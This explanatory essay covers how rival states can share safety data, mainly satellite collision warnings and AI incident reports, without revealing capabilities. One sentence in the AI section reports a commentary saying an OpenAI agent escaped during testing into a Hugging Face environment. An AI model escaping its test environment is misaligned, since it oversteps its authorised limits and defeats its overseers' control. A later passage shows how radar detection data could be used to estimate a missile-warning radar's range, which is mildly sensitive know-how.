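# Sharing safety information between rival states without revealing capabilities

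## Why rival states would share safety data, and what they fear

Safety data is information used mainly to prevent or limit accidents, including warnings, incident reports, test results and protective methods. Rival governments sometimes share it, even while planning for a possible war with each other. The US military sends collision warnings to satellite operators worldwide, including those of China and Russia. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), as ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

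### The dilemma

A warning can prevent an accident that would hurt both sides, but it can also show a rival what the sender can detect or build, or has failed to control. Leakage is whatever a recipient can infer about the sender's capabilities from the data or from the fact that the sender shared it. Suppose one state warns another that a metal fragment five centimetres across will pass close to one of the recipient's satellites on Thursday. The recipient can move the satellite, but it also learns that the sender can track a fragment of that size at that height. If warnings about smaller fragments never arrive, the recipient can guess the smallest size the sender can track.

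Arms control has long had the same difficulty. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements to limit weapons are rare mainly because each state must see enough of the other's arming to verify compliance, but not so much that the other's security suffers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the test-ban talks of early 1963 as an example. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided useful evidence, but they would also have given the inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

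A state can reveal less by sending a safety warning than by admitting inspectors, who search for information themselves. The state chooses what to put in the warning and can leave out how it knows about the danger. But because a rival chose the contents, the recipient has to decide whether to believe them.

Governments accept the risk mostly out of self-interest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several motives. Some dangers cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Rivals may also want to reduce the uncertainty that leads to unintended escalation. And a state with a technical lead may share a technology because its own safety depends on its rival having it too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the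 unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both governments saw the benefit, and the early devices were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

American policymakers made the opposite decision about Pakistan, withholding the same devices. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), one reason was that better control over launch might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger. Earlier contact between experts had also helped the exchange with Moscow, while the lack of it impeded cooperation with both Pakistan and China.

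Bucknall and colleagues describe four fears about joint work on AI safety: it might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give a hostile partner an opening to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. Exposing secrets is leakage. Helping a rival catch up is a separate loss, because the sender hands over something useful even if the recipient infers nothing about the sender from it. A state can reduce leakage by removing details from a message, but this does little good when the useful part of the message is also the part that helps the rival.

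### Tracking objects in orbit

A space surveillance network consists of the radars, telescopes and computers that a state uses to track objects in orbit. Radars measure distance directly, and some can follow many objects at once. Telescopes need clear skies and the right light, but they are particularly useful above about 5,000 kilometres, according to a fact sheet from the Secure World Foundation (2024), which works on the sustainable use of space. Analysts use these observations to maintain a catalogue of tracked objects and their orbits. The United States has the largest network and the most complete catalogue, with more than 45,000 objects in June 2024. Russia's catalogue is relatively comprehensive, and China is still building up its network. The American and Russian networks make heavy use of radars whose main purpose is missile warning, and the Secure World Foundation thinks the same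 is likely true of the Chinese army's large radars. A state therefore has reason to guard even its data about dead satellites, because the data may come from a radar that is also used for missile warning.

No tracking network watches every object all the time, so analysts use models of the forces acting on an object, such as the pressure of sunlight, to predict where it will be between observations. A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, distinguishes conjunctions between two working satellites, between a satellite and a piece of debris, and between two pieces of debris. Nobody can steer debris, so in the last case observers can do little except wait. An operator warned in time can often move a working satellite out of the way, and operators generally do so when the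 chance of a collision exceeds one in ten thousand. But even an operator that knows its own satellite's orbit precisely usually knows the orbits of other objects less well, and depends on whoever runs a good network for that information.

Debris, meaning any artificial object in orbit that no longer functions, endangers every operator in the same orbits, whoever made it. The European Space Agency estimates that a fragment larger than one centimetre can do catastrophic damage (ESA 2025). As of 2 November 2026, the agency counted about 15,800 working satellites and about 47,360 objects of all kinds that surveillance networks regularly track (ESA 2026). The agency estimates from models that there are also about 1.5 million pieces of debris between one and ten centimetres across. The tracked objects are therefore only about three per cent of everything large enough to wreck a satellite.

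All three powers have contributed to the debris. ESA's annual environment report (2026) lists the break-ups that left the most catalogued fragments. They include those of the Chinese satellite Fengyun-1C in 2007, the Russian Cosmos-2251 and the American Iridium 33, which collided in 2009, and two Chinese rocket stages in 2022 and 2024. Fengyun-1C broke up at about 850 kilometres, where fragments stay in orbit for a long time and cross the paths of every country's satellites. ESA expects collisions among objects already in low orbits to keep adding debris even if all launches stopped. Debris also endangers crews. In November 2025 three Chinese astronauts had to return in a different spacecraft because a window in their own had cracked, most probably from a debris strike, as Space.com reported in *China's Shenzhou 20 astronauts return to Earth on different spacecraft* (2025).

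### AI models, evaluations and incidents

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies train them on large clusters of specialised chips, and many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers may count how many hacking problems a model solves, or try to coax it into giving help its developer has ruled out.

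An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its authorised limits. A 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a recent case in which an agent from the American company OpenAI reportedly escaped during testing into an environment of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentary cites the event as a reason for the United States and China to keep talking.

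Companies, rather than governments, hold most of the data about such events. Developers often keep proprietary control over key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), a summary of an international scientific assessment. Public incident databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they miss whatever firms keep to themselves. In orbit, by contrast, the US Space Force runs the sensors, keeps the catalogue and issues the warnings. A government that wants to warn a rival about an AI incident must first find out about it, and may have to rely on a firm with trade secrets and a reputation to protect. Some governments have begun to require incident reporting. By January 2025 all three of China's regulations on AI systems demanded some form of it, and RAND suggests that American officials could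 learn from China's experience.

### Four kinds of safety data

Warnings of a present danger lose their value fastest, often within days. The recipient mainly needs the conclusion, so the sender can keep most of the evidence to itself. What a warning reveals depends on who created the danger. A satellite warning often concerns debris that the sender did not create, so it reveals something about the sender's sensors but nothing discreditable. A state that warns of an AI agent that has escaped control may be admitting that the agent came from its own country.

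Incident reports explain what went wrong so that others can avoid it. In 2021 the American squadron that then tracked objects in orbit found that a collision had caused the previously unexplained breakup of a Chinese satellite, YunHai 1-02. Silverstein writes that analysts concluded the satellite had hit a small piece of debris from a Russian launch. RAND considers incident reporting a safer subject for talks with China than technical cooperation. That seems right for rules about who must report, how soon, and what counts as an incident. A full account of how a model got past its safeguards is more sensitive, because it also describes what the model can do.

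Test results are harder to share safely because they often measure the capabilities a state wants to hide. A model's score on hacking problems helps its developer decide on safeguards, but it also helps a foreign intelligence service estimate how capable the model would be as a weapon. The test itself can be sensitive. RAND notes that an evaluation of offensive hacking could also be used to train a model to hack.

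Protective methods, such as permissive action links, keep their value longest, and a state that has shared one cannot take it back. Many protective methods for AI also make systems more useful. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly and can steer it towards whatever values the trainer prefers. Research into the inner workings of models is aimed at assurance, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Protective methods may also lead a military to trust its AI more and so give it more to do. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will eventually find most of these methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

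### Four questions to ask of any exchange

A government considering an exchange needs to know what information the recipient needs to act, what else the recipient could infer, whether the recipient can check the data, and what the sender gets in return. Daley asks similar questions about a proposed scheme for monitoring the training of large AI models, and adds that information can arrive too late to be useful. If a monitor detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the other side finds out too late to prevent the copying.

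The recipient often needs to know surprisingly little. A satellite operator needs to know when the other object will pass, how closely, and how sure the sender is, but not which radar made the observation. It also needs the warning early, because some satellites take several orbits to move clear and their operators cannot wait for a better measurement. The minimum is less settled for AI. A government that hears of a runaway foreign AI agent presumably needs to know what to look for on its own networks and what might stop the agent, but not how the developer trained the model.

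A rival may be able to infer more from shared information over time, because it keeps what it receives. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. Future software may also extract more from stored data than current software can. One remedy is to fix in advance how much the other side will see. The Open Skies Treaty let member states fly over each other's territory, but Bucknall and colleagues note that the observing aircraft could carry only certified sensors of a set resolution, and that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight.

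Checking safety information is difficult even where both sides have good instruments. In April 2021 European observers put the chance of a collision between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body at one in five, while other analyses put it at one in fifty. Later that year China told the United Nations that it had twice moved its space station to avoid satellites of Starlink, the American internet network. The United States denied that any of them had come close enough to endanger the station. Silverstein cannot say whether the two governments differed in their measurements, their models or their tolerance of risk. A state receiving a report about AI has even less to check it against, because it cannot observe a foreign company's servers the way it can track a satellite. In September 2026 The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* described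 the realistic aim of the talks between Washington and Beijing as "somewhere to report an incident and be believed". A sender can make its report easier to believe by supplying evidence, but the evidence is usually what reveals its capabilities.

A state that shares safety data can benefit without receiving data in return. If it helps a rival avoid a collision, it spares its own satellites the fragments. It may also gain a working contact for the next emergency, or warnings in exchange. A state sees less to gain when it believes it is about to win. Daley argues that if a lead in frontier AI conferred a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have little reason to join in reciprocal warning, however much the laggard wanted it. Even without such an advantage, a leader may limit what it will discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent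 AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers, and would exclude export controls and access to American models from negotiation.

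## How a satellite collision warning is made

The American collision-warning service grew out of missile defence. The military began cataloguing satellites so that its sensors could keep finding them and would not mistake one for an incoming missile. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA, the civil space agency, worked with the military to protect astronauts using the same tracking. The service expanded greatly after the Iridium–Cosmos collision of 2009 and now covers every working satellite. In its handbook for satellite operators, NASA (2026) warns that the process grew piecemeal over fifty years and has some oddities that newcomers may not expect.

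The operator of a working satellite 700 kilometres up may well receive a warning four or five days before it passes close to a piece of debris. The process that produces this warning starts with a handful of radar echoes.

### From observations to a catalogue

Two squadrons of the US Space Force are mainly responsible for producing collision warnings. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, at Vandenberg in California, maintains the catalogue, analyses launches and break-ups, and supports crewed flights. The 19th, at Dahlgren in Virginia, looks for conjunctions and, according to the U.S. Space Force's *19th Space Defense Squadron*, also assigns tasks to the sensors. Both belong to Mission Delta 2, whose other squadrons run many of the sensors. The 20th Space Surveillance Squadron operates a large radar in Florida and the Space Fence radar in the Marshall Islands, and the 15th operates telescopes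 in Hawaii, New Mexico and on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

The U.S. Space Force's *Mission Delta 2* put the number of tracked objects at 47,800 in April 2025. About 11,400 were working satellites and 18,900 were debris. The remaining 17,500 were "analyst objects", which sensors have detected but analysts have usually not yet matched to a launch. By February 2026 the total was nearly 50,000, according to U.S. Space Forces - Space's *How S4S-CJFSC supports human spaceflight, NASA* (2026).

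Most of the sensors also have other duties, so staff sort the objects into priority categories and send each site a list. The site works out which requests it can meet, given its location, its power and its other duties that day. Military needs come first, along with special cases such as crewed flight. A piece of debris may therefore get little attention until it threatens something, when staff can raise its priority or request observations from more sensors. Even so, Defense Daily reported that the 18th squadron collects hundreds of thousands of observations a day.

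A computer calculates an object's orbit from observations by starting with its previous orbit, comparing the predicted positions with the observed ones, and adjusting the orbit until the two match as closely as possible. The same calculation produces a covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the predicted position is in each direction. The uncertainty grows as the prediction extends further into the future. In low orbits it grows fastest along the direction of travel, because small errors in estimating air resistance put the predicted position ahead of or behind the object.

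This process is mostly automatic. An analyst steps in when the calculation fails or for special cases, which are typically of military interest. The 18th squadron's main catalogue software, described in Ayre's *ATLAS*, generated more than 22.4 million sets of orbital data in roughly its first six months of service. That is about 120,000 a day, or between two and three a day for each tracked object.

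### Screening for close approaches

Staff at Dahlgren screen active satellites against the whole catalogue one to three times a day. The software moves an imaginary volume, usually an ellipsoid, along a satellite's predicted path and picks out every object that enters it. If the satellite's operator cooperates, the software does this twice, once with the orbit the military calculated from its own tracking and once with the operator's ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions that includes any planned manoeuvres. It also compares the operators' ephemerides with one another.

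The US government is moving this service from the military to a civil agency, the Office of Space Commerce. The new system, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), uses the same military software but runs more often. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) lists six routine screenings a day. Two compare every object with every other, and four compare working satellites with everything else. For a satellite between 500 and 750 kilometres up, the screening volume is a box measuring 0.4 kilometres vertically and 25 kilometres both along and across the satellite's track, and the search runs five days ahead. The box is flat because trackers can predict an object's height much better than its place along the orbit. For satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the box measures 24.5 kilometres in every direction and the search runs ten days ahead.

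Most objects that enter such a box will miss the satellite by kilometres. NASA still prefers a large box to one that catches only the likeliest collisions, because the extra results show an operator what else is nearby if the satellite has to move.

In September 2020, the military was watching about 3,200 working satellites and issued an average of 25 high-interest warnings a day, 15 for satellites in orbits near the Earth and ten for those further out (Chiles, 2020, *18 SPCS now predicts debris-on-debris collisions in space*). ESA now counts almost five times as many working satellites, so the number of warnings is presumably much higher. Routine messages are far more numerous than these warnings, since every conjunction produces one and each new screening updates it.

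### What the message contains

If the debris enters the satellite's box, the system generates a conjunction data message (CDM). This is the standard message that tells a satellite operator when, how closely and with what uncertainty two objects will pass. The format comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common standards. The CCSDS's *Conjunction Data Message* (2024), a draft revision, describes its purpose as a common basis for exchange between those who predict conjunctions and those who operate satellites. The main fields are these:

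| Field | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Time of closest approach | The moment at which the two objects will be nearest |
| Miss distance | The predicted distance between them at that moment |
| Relative velocity | How fast, and in which direction, one passes the other |
| Positions and velocities | Where each object should be at that moment, and how it is moving |
| Covariances | How uncertain each predicted position is, in each direction |
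| Collision probability | The chance that the two objects will hit each other |

The military posts these messages on a website, Space-Track, where registered operators collect them. An operator without an account may still get basic information by email in an emergency if the military has the operator's address.

Anyone who registers on the same site can also get a much coarser product, the two-line element set. Each set describes one object's orbit in two lines of figures, including the orbit's tilt, how far it departs from a circle, and how many times a day the object completes it. With these figures, a simple standard model can predict the object's position roughly, but well enough to point a radar or telescope at it, which is what the military designed the sets for. The model does not produce a usable covariance, however. NASA needed one to calculate collision probabilities for the International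 Space Station, so the military built a second, more precise catalogue, which is the source of the messages. NASA advises operators not to use two-line elements for collision warnings, and cautions that some commercial services still do.

*Advancing Concepts for Global Coordination on SSA*, a 2025 study by American and European officials (Borowitz, Pérez Hernández and colleagues), describes a TraCSS catalogue that offers more accurate orbits once a day but leaves out the covariances. Without them, an outsider could estimate how closely two objects should pass, but not how likely they are to collide.

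### Calculating the collision probability

The collision probability depends on the objects' sizes, predicted positions and covariances. The usual method dates from the space shuttle programme, and Foster and Estes first published it in 1992. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) explains it step by step.

Only the position of one object relative to the other matters. Subtracting one predicted position from the other gives the miss vector, whose length is the miss distance. The uncertainties combine too. If the errors in the two positions are independent, the covariance of the relative position is simply the sum of the two:

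C = C₁ + C₂

The method treats each object as a sphere and adds the two radii to get a combined radius, R. The objects collide if their centres come within R of each other. It makes no difference which object is assigned the combined size and which the combined uncertainty, so one can picture the satellite as a sphere of radius R in a known position and the debris as a point somewhere in a cloud described by C.

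The two objects usually pass each other at more than ten kilometres a second, so the encounter lasts only a fraction of a second. In that time their paths are practically straight and the cloud hardly changes. Relative to the debris, the satellite sweeps out a long, straight cylinder of radius R, and they collide if the debris is anywhere inside it. Because the debris's position along the cylinder does not matter, the calculation needs only the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, known as the conjunction plane.

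Suh, Hibbard and colleagues (2024), in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis*, write the projection as a matrix product. Let Q be the matrix whose two rows are perpendicular unit vectors lying in the conjunction plane. The projected covariance is then

C′ = Q C Qᵀ

In the plane, the cloud of possible positions becomes an ellipse. If the x and z axes point along the ellipse's own axes, two numbers describe it completely: σx and σz, the standard deviations in each direction. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, the collision probability is the share of the distribution that falls inside a disc D of radius R, centred on the miss vector (x, z):

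P = 1/(2πσxσz) · ∬_D exp(−½(u²/σx² + w²/σz²)) du dw

This integral has no simple exact solution, so operators evaluate it numerically. When R is small compared with σx and σz, however, the function barely changes across the disc. One can then take its value at the centre and multiply by the disc's area, πR²:

P ≈ R²/(2σxσz) · exp(−½(x²/σx² + z²/σz²))

Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* that the shortcut becomes unreliable for large objects with very small uncertainties. For most encounters, it is accurate enough to show how the result behaves.

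Greater uncertainty has two opposite effects in this formula. It makes the fraction at the front smaller, because the possible positions spread over a larger area and a smaller share of them falls inside the disc. But it also makes the exponential larger, because the same miss distance is fewer standard deviations and therefore less reassuring.

### How worse data can hide a danger

Let the combined radius be 10 metres and the predicted miss distance 200 metres, all of it along the x axis. If both standard deviations are 100 metres, then

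P ≈ 10²/(2 × 100 × 100) × exp(−½ × 200²/100²) = 0.005 × 0.135 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻⁴

That is about one chance in 1,500. Suppose instead that the operator has only coarse data, with both standard deviations at 1,000 metres:

P ≈ 10²/(2 × 1,000 × 1,000) × exp(−½ × 200²/1,000²) = 0.00005 × 0.98 ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is about one chance in 20,000. The usual threshold for moving a satellite, which NASA's handbook recommends, is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The operator would therefore move the satellite with the better data but not with the coarser data, even though the objects and the predicted miss are the same.

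More precise data can also bring the probability down, for a better reason:

| Standard deviation in each direction | Collision probability | Above the 10⁻⁴ threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 100 m | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| 141 m | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ (the maximum) | Yes |
| 300 m | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | No |

The collision probability is low when the standard deviation is 50 metres, because the operator can be fairly sure that the debris will miss, and also when it is 1,000 metres, because the operator hardly knows where the debris will be. For this encounter, the operator gets an alarm only if the standard deviation is between about 65 and 690 metres. A conjunction is in the "dilution region" when more uncertainty would lower the probability, and Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*,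 treat this as a known deficiency of the measure. One safeguard is to calculate the highest probability that any plausible uncertainty could give. Satcat's *Risk Metrics*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes showing operators this maximum next to the ordinary probability.

A state may blur its tracking data to protect secrets before passing it to a rival. Blurring makes the warnings less precise, and it can also turn a warning into an all-clear if the recipient relies on the usual threshold.

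### The operator's own calculation

The military's part mostly ends once it sends the message. It leaves the operator, or a company the operator hires, to assess how serious each conjunction is. NASA has its own analysts for this, with one team for crewed missions and another for about a hundred robotic spacecraft.

An operator has good reason to redo the calculation, because it knows things about its own satellite that the military does not. *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025) explains why NASA and the military often calculate different collision probabilities for the same encounter despite using essentially the same formula.

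The military and NASA can calculate different collision probabilities partly because they use different sizes for the objects. The military generally assumes a radius of 5 metres for any satellite, 3 metres for a rocket body and 1 metre for a piece of debris. NASA knows how big its own satellites are and estimates the size of debris from its brightness or the strength of its radar echo. The probability depends on the square of the combined radius, so for a satellite with a true radius of 2 metres and a fragment with a radius of 10 centimetres, the military's values would give a probability about eight times too high.

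The orbits may differ as well. NASA's analysts update both objects' orbits by hand, choosing which observations to use, while the military relies on its automatic process for almost everything. NASA also recalculates as soon as new tracking data arrives, whereas the military usually issues messages every eight hours, so NASA's figure may be several hours more current. Newman considers neither result wrong, but advises NASA to rely on its own. The geometry makes a smaller difference. The military's software often integrates over a square drawn around the disc because this is quicker, which raises the probability for small objects by about 27 per cent.

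### Deciding whether to move

Before acting on a high collision probability, the operator needs to check that the data are good enough to base a decision on. If sensors have not tracked the debris for some time, its predicted position may be so inaccurate that a manoeuvre could increase the danger. The military can look for the debris again, but this takes time, so NASA asks operators in low orbits to submit their planned paths seven days ahead.

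The operator then has to choose when to move the satellite. An early manoeuvre can be smaller and less disruptive to the satellite's work than a late one, because a slight change of speed has days to build up into a safe distance. But in most cases the estimated risk falls as new observations come in, so an operator who waits will often find there was no need to move. NASA offers no firm rule and says the choice often depends on practical matters such as who will be on duty.

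When an operator does move a satellite, NASA recommends cutting the collision probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Reducing it further does little for the satellite's safety over its lifetime. In the example with standard deviations of 100 metres, the operator would have to increase the miss distance from 200 metres to about 385 metres. The operator should also send the new path for screening before the manoeuvre, in case it leads towards another object.

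If the other object is a working satellite, its operator has probably received a warning too and may be planning to move. If both operators move their satellites without coordinating, they can put them on a collision course. NASA therefore tells the operators to contact each other, agree which satellite will move, and keep the other on its published path until the encounter is over.

### Why unannounced manoeuvres spoil predictions

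Models of physical forces are enough to predict the path of a dead object, but an operator can also change a working satellite's path. The catalogue's predictions are based on past observations, so they don't include manoeuvres the operator has planned and just continue the old orbit.

If a satellite in a circular orbit manoeuvres to change its speed by just one centimetre a second along its direction of travel, it drifts away from the position predicted in the catalogue by an average of about three centimetres a second. After a day it is about 2.6 kilometres from that position, or thirteen times the miss distance in the example. The covariance doesn't account for this drift, because it reflects errors in measurement and modelling, not the operator's intentions. The calculated probability can therefore be quite wrong even when it looks precise.

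After a satellite manoeuvres, sensors have to find it again and collect enough new observations to fit a new orbit. Until then, every prediction involving that satellite is suspect. Lage and colleagues consider missing knowledge of manoeuvres the most important source of error in predicting the path of someone else's satellite. Only the operator can supply this knowledge in advance, no matter how many radars track the satellite.

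NASA asks operators to report each manoeuvre in advance and to publish their satellites' predicted paths, up to three times a day for satellites below 500 kilometres. It finds the argument that these predictions contain valuable commercial secrets "simply not compelling". Satellites that steer themselves need the same openness, and NASA says they must not manoeuvre until others have had time to check the new path. Military operators have a stronger reason for secrecy, because an adversary could also use a published path to target the satellite. Suh and colleagues mention anti-satellite weapons as one reason some operators see sharing as a serious threat.

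### Why two tracking systems disagree

The European Union runs its own warning service, EU Space Surveillance and Tracking (EU SST), with sensors from fifteen member states. Borowitz and colleagues compared it with TraCSS to learn why the same encounter can produce different warnings. Both systems use CDMs in the standard format, but almost everything that goes into the messages differs: the sensors, screening volume size, screening timing, assumed object sizes, and methods for fitting orbits and calculating risk. They also use different methods to judge whether an operator's stated covariance is realistic.

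Solar activity heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which slows satellites in low orbits. The European system gets its data on these conditions from a public American source, while TraCSS uses US military data that outsiders cannot see. Because their forecasts of air resistance differ, the two systems will predict slightly different positions for the same object.

The American and European systems also use different thresholds. In low orbits, the American criteria for an emergency are a probability above 10⁻⁴, a miss distance under one kilometre and less than three days to go. The standard European threshold for a "high interest event" is a probability above 5 × 10⁻⁴ within three days. In the example with standard deviations of 300 metres, the probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Even with identical measurements, the American system would declare an emergency and the European one would not recommend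 a manoeuvre.

The study identifies these causes but does not measure how often, or by how much, the two systems disagree. It describes cases where the systems reach different verdicts as the most urgent, especially when one operator relies on the American system and the other on the European one. The two operators could then receive contradictory advice about the same encounter without knowing it.

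Borowitz and colleagues separate information about how a system works from the data that passes through it. They list 34 questions that tracking services could ask one another, such as how often they screen and how they estimate an object's size. The answers would explain many of the differences without revealing any observations. For live data, they favour exchanging CDMs and the related predicted paths whenever either side considers an encounter high-risk and at least one of the satellites is registered with one of the systems. Sharing everything, including raw sensor data, would allow the fullest comparison, but they think security and commercial concerns probably rule it out for now, "even between close partners".

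## What the surveillance networks keep secret, and why

The US military gives rough tracking data to anyone who opens a free account on Space-Track, and better data to smaller groups. U.S. Space Command's *Space-Track.org Demonstration*, an official guide to the site, describes most of what the first three groups in this table receive:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Any registered user | Catalogue entries with a general size, two-line elements, re-entry predictions, and basic details of conjunctions between two pieces of debris |
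| Operators of working satellites | All of the above, plus CDMs for their own satellites, a directory of other operators, and any planned manoeuvres that others choose to share |
| Partners with a signed agreement | More services, faster delivery, and the high-accuracy catalogue |
| Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Classified intelligence on Russian and Chinese activity in orbit |

The site has more than 180,000 users, but only 142 companies, 35 countries and seven academic organisations have signed agreements. Space Command describes only in general terms what these partners get. The detail about the high-accuracy catalogue comes from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon plans to transfer 'high accuracy' space tracking data to Commerce* (2023). The last row is recent and comes from Militarnyi's *US Begins Sharing Data on Russian, Chinese Space Activities With Allies*, which relays a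 2025 report in The Times. It covers the work of Space Delta 9, a Space Force unit whose activities the United States had previously kept to itself.

The civil system that is replacing the military service is meant to be more open. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy* (2025) will let anyone without an account see precise orbits without covariances, the predicted paths that operators submit, and notices of conjunctions serious enough for an alert. CDMs are still for registered users only. Operators get them for their own satellites, and governments get them for every satellite affiliated with their country. Both may pass CDMs on only to firms under contract, but they may publish material derived from a CDM if the original can't be recovered from it. In June 2026 the Office of Space Commerce did not yet list the precise orbits among its public products, and its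 open-data service was not running.

### Orbits of classified satellites

In 2018 the American catalogue contained more than 900 objects marked "no elements available", meaning the military listed them without their orbits. Militaries usually hide a satellite's orbit because others can use it to predict when the satellite will be overhead. People on the ground can then hide whatever a reconnaissance satellite might photograph, or choose when to jam a communications satellite. In March 1999, because of NATO's operations in Yugoslavia, US Space Command withheld even the unclassified orbits of military satellites. SpaceWar reported concern that a hostile force could use them to work out when the satellites were in range.

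The military also hides objects launched on the same rocket as a secret satellite. A rocket's upper stage often ends up in an orbit close to that of its payload, so publishing the stage's orbit would help an observer find the satellite. Insiders quoted in Breaking Defense's *Intel Community's Secrecy Culture Frustrates DoD Sat Safety Effort* (2019) complained that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, had even classified the orbits of amateur and educational satellites, some of them ten-centimetre cubes, because they had shared a launch with one of its eavesdropping satellites. As the orbits drift apart, each reveals less about the other. Phillips argues in *Tracking off-the-books satellites with low perigees* that the hidden orbits of some old rocket stages no longer reveal anything.

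At least one entry in the public catalogue may be deliberately misleading. The Secure World Foundation cites an analysis by hobbyists, according to which a space shuttle released a satellite called Prowler in 1990 to inspect Russian satellites at close range. The United States has never acknowledged the satellite, and the catalogue lists it as an extra rocket body from the launch.

### Precise orbits and covariances

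Until 2010, operators who received an American warning got little more than a name, a time and a miss distance. The military then began giving them the precise positions and covariances of both objects, in a private area of Space-Track. Bird's *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data*, an account from US Strategic Command, attributes this arrangement to the sensitivity of the data but does not explain why they are sensitive.

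One reason for the secrecy is probably that sharing position estimates reveals how accurate the tracking network is. An operator often knows the position of its own satellite better than anyone else does. If the Americans send it their estimate, it can subtract one from the other to calculate the American error. After hundreds of messages, it would know how well the network performs at that height and how quickly its predictions become inaccurate.

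A covariance reveals much of this without any comparison, and for debris as well. Suppose two messages about the same fragment arrive eight hours apart, and the uncertainty drops from 300 metres in the first to 50 in the second. A sensor must have observed the fragment in between. The recipient can list the places the fragment passed over in those hours and, after enough such cases, work out where the sensor is likely to be.

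The Office of Space Commerce doesn't say why it leaves covariances out of the orbits it publishes, but the omission would make this kind of analysis harder.

### Sensors, raw measurements and radar sizes

The locations of most American sensors are public, and a rival could find a large radar in satellite photographs anyway. The Secure World Foundation notes that the network also includes several classified or experimental sensors, about which little is known.

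The sensitivity of the sensors is a more valuable secret. Space Command tells satellite builders that ten centimetres is the smallest size its network can track reliably. Yet the Secure World Foundation reports that the Space Fence radar can track marble-sized objects in low orbits, though not continuously, because it is at a single site. Regular warnings about fragments that small would reveal that the network's tracking had improved.

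A rival could also apply that knowledge to things other than debris. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so the smallest radar cross-section it can detect grows at the same rate:

σ_min ∝ R⁴

The radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly an object reflects radar, and R is the distance. Suppose a rival learns that a radar can just detect a cross-section of 0.001 square metres at 1,000 kilometres. If the rival has a missile warhead with a cross-section of 0.016 square metres, the same radar should be able to see it at

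R = 1,000 × (0.016/0.001)^¼ = 2,000 km

The real calculation is less exact because operators can change how they use a radar, but even a rough estimate for a missile-warning radar would help an enemy.

This helps explain why the public catalogue sorts objects into broad size classes instead of giving measured cross-sections. The exact cross-section of a faint object would supply one of the numbers in this calculation, and changes in it over time could show whether a satellite was tumbling. An object's estimated size is less sensitive. The civil policy makes public a separate NASA catalogue of masses and sizes, which draws partly on American sensor data.

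None of the official product lists includes raw measurements. A raw measurement would show directly which sensor saw an object, when, and with how much error, whereas an orbit combines many observations.

### Planned manoeuvres

Information about manoeuvres mostly belongs to the satellites' operators, and the network keeps it confidential for them. On Space-Track, operators decide whether to share their plans with everyone or only with Space Command. Space Command warns that operators who keep their contact details private may lose time in an emergency, because it has to ask their permission before putting another operator in touch with them.

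TraCSS publishes the plans operators intend to carry out but not the candidate manoeuvres they are only considering. According to the policy, candidate manoeuvres and reports of malfunctions stay within the US government. Withholding candidate manoeuvres makes sense for safety, since other operators might otherwise plan around a path the satellite never takes. It is harder to justify withholding malfunction reports on those grounds, because other operators may need to avoid a satellite that cannot steer.

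### Encounters with unlisted satellites

The military screens working satellites against everything it tracks, including objects it does not publish. In 2010, according to Bird, it tracked about 6,000 unpublished objects. Some were classified, and analysts had too little data to catalogue the others. The military also had legal authority to warn any operator in an emergency, even one without an agreement. An operator could therefore get a warning about a satellite that the military did not officially acknowledge.

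Such a warning reveals that something is there, but a full CDM also gives the object's position and velocity, three numbers each, which are enough to determine its orbit. An operator with the data it needs to assess the danger for itself could therefore also work out where to look for the classified satellite next week.

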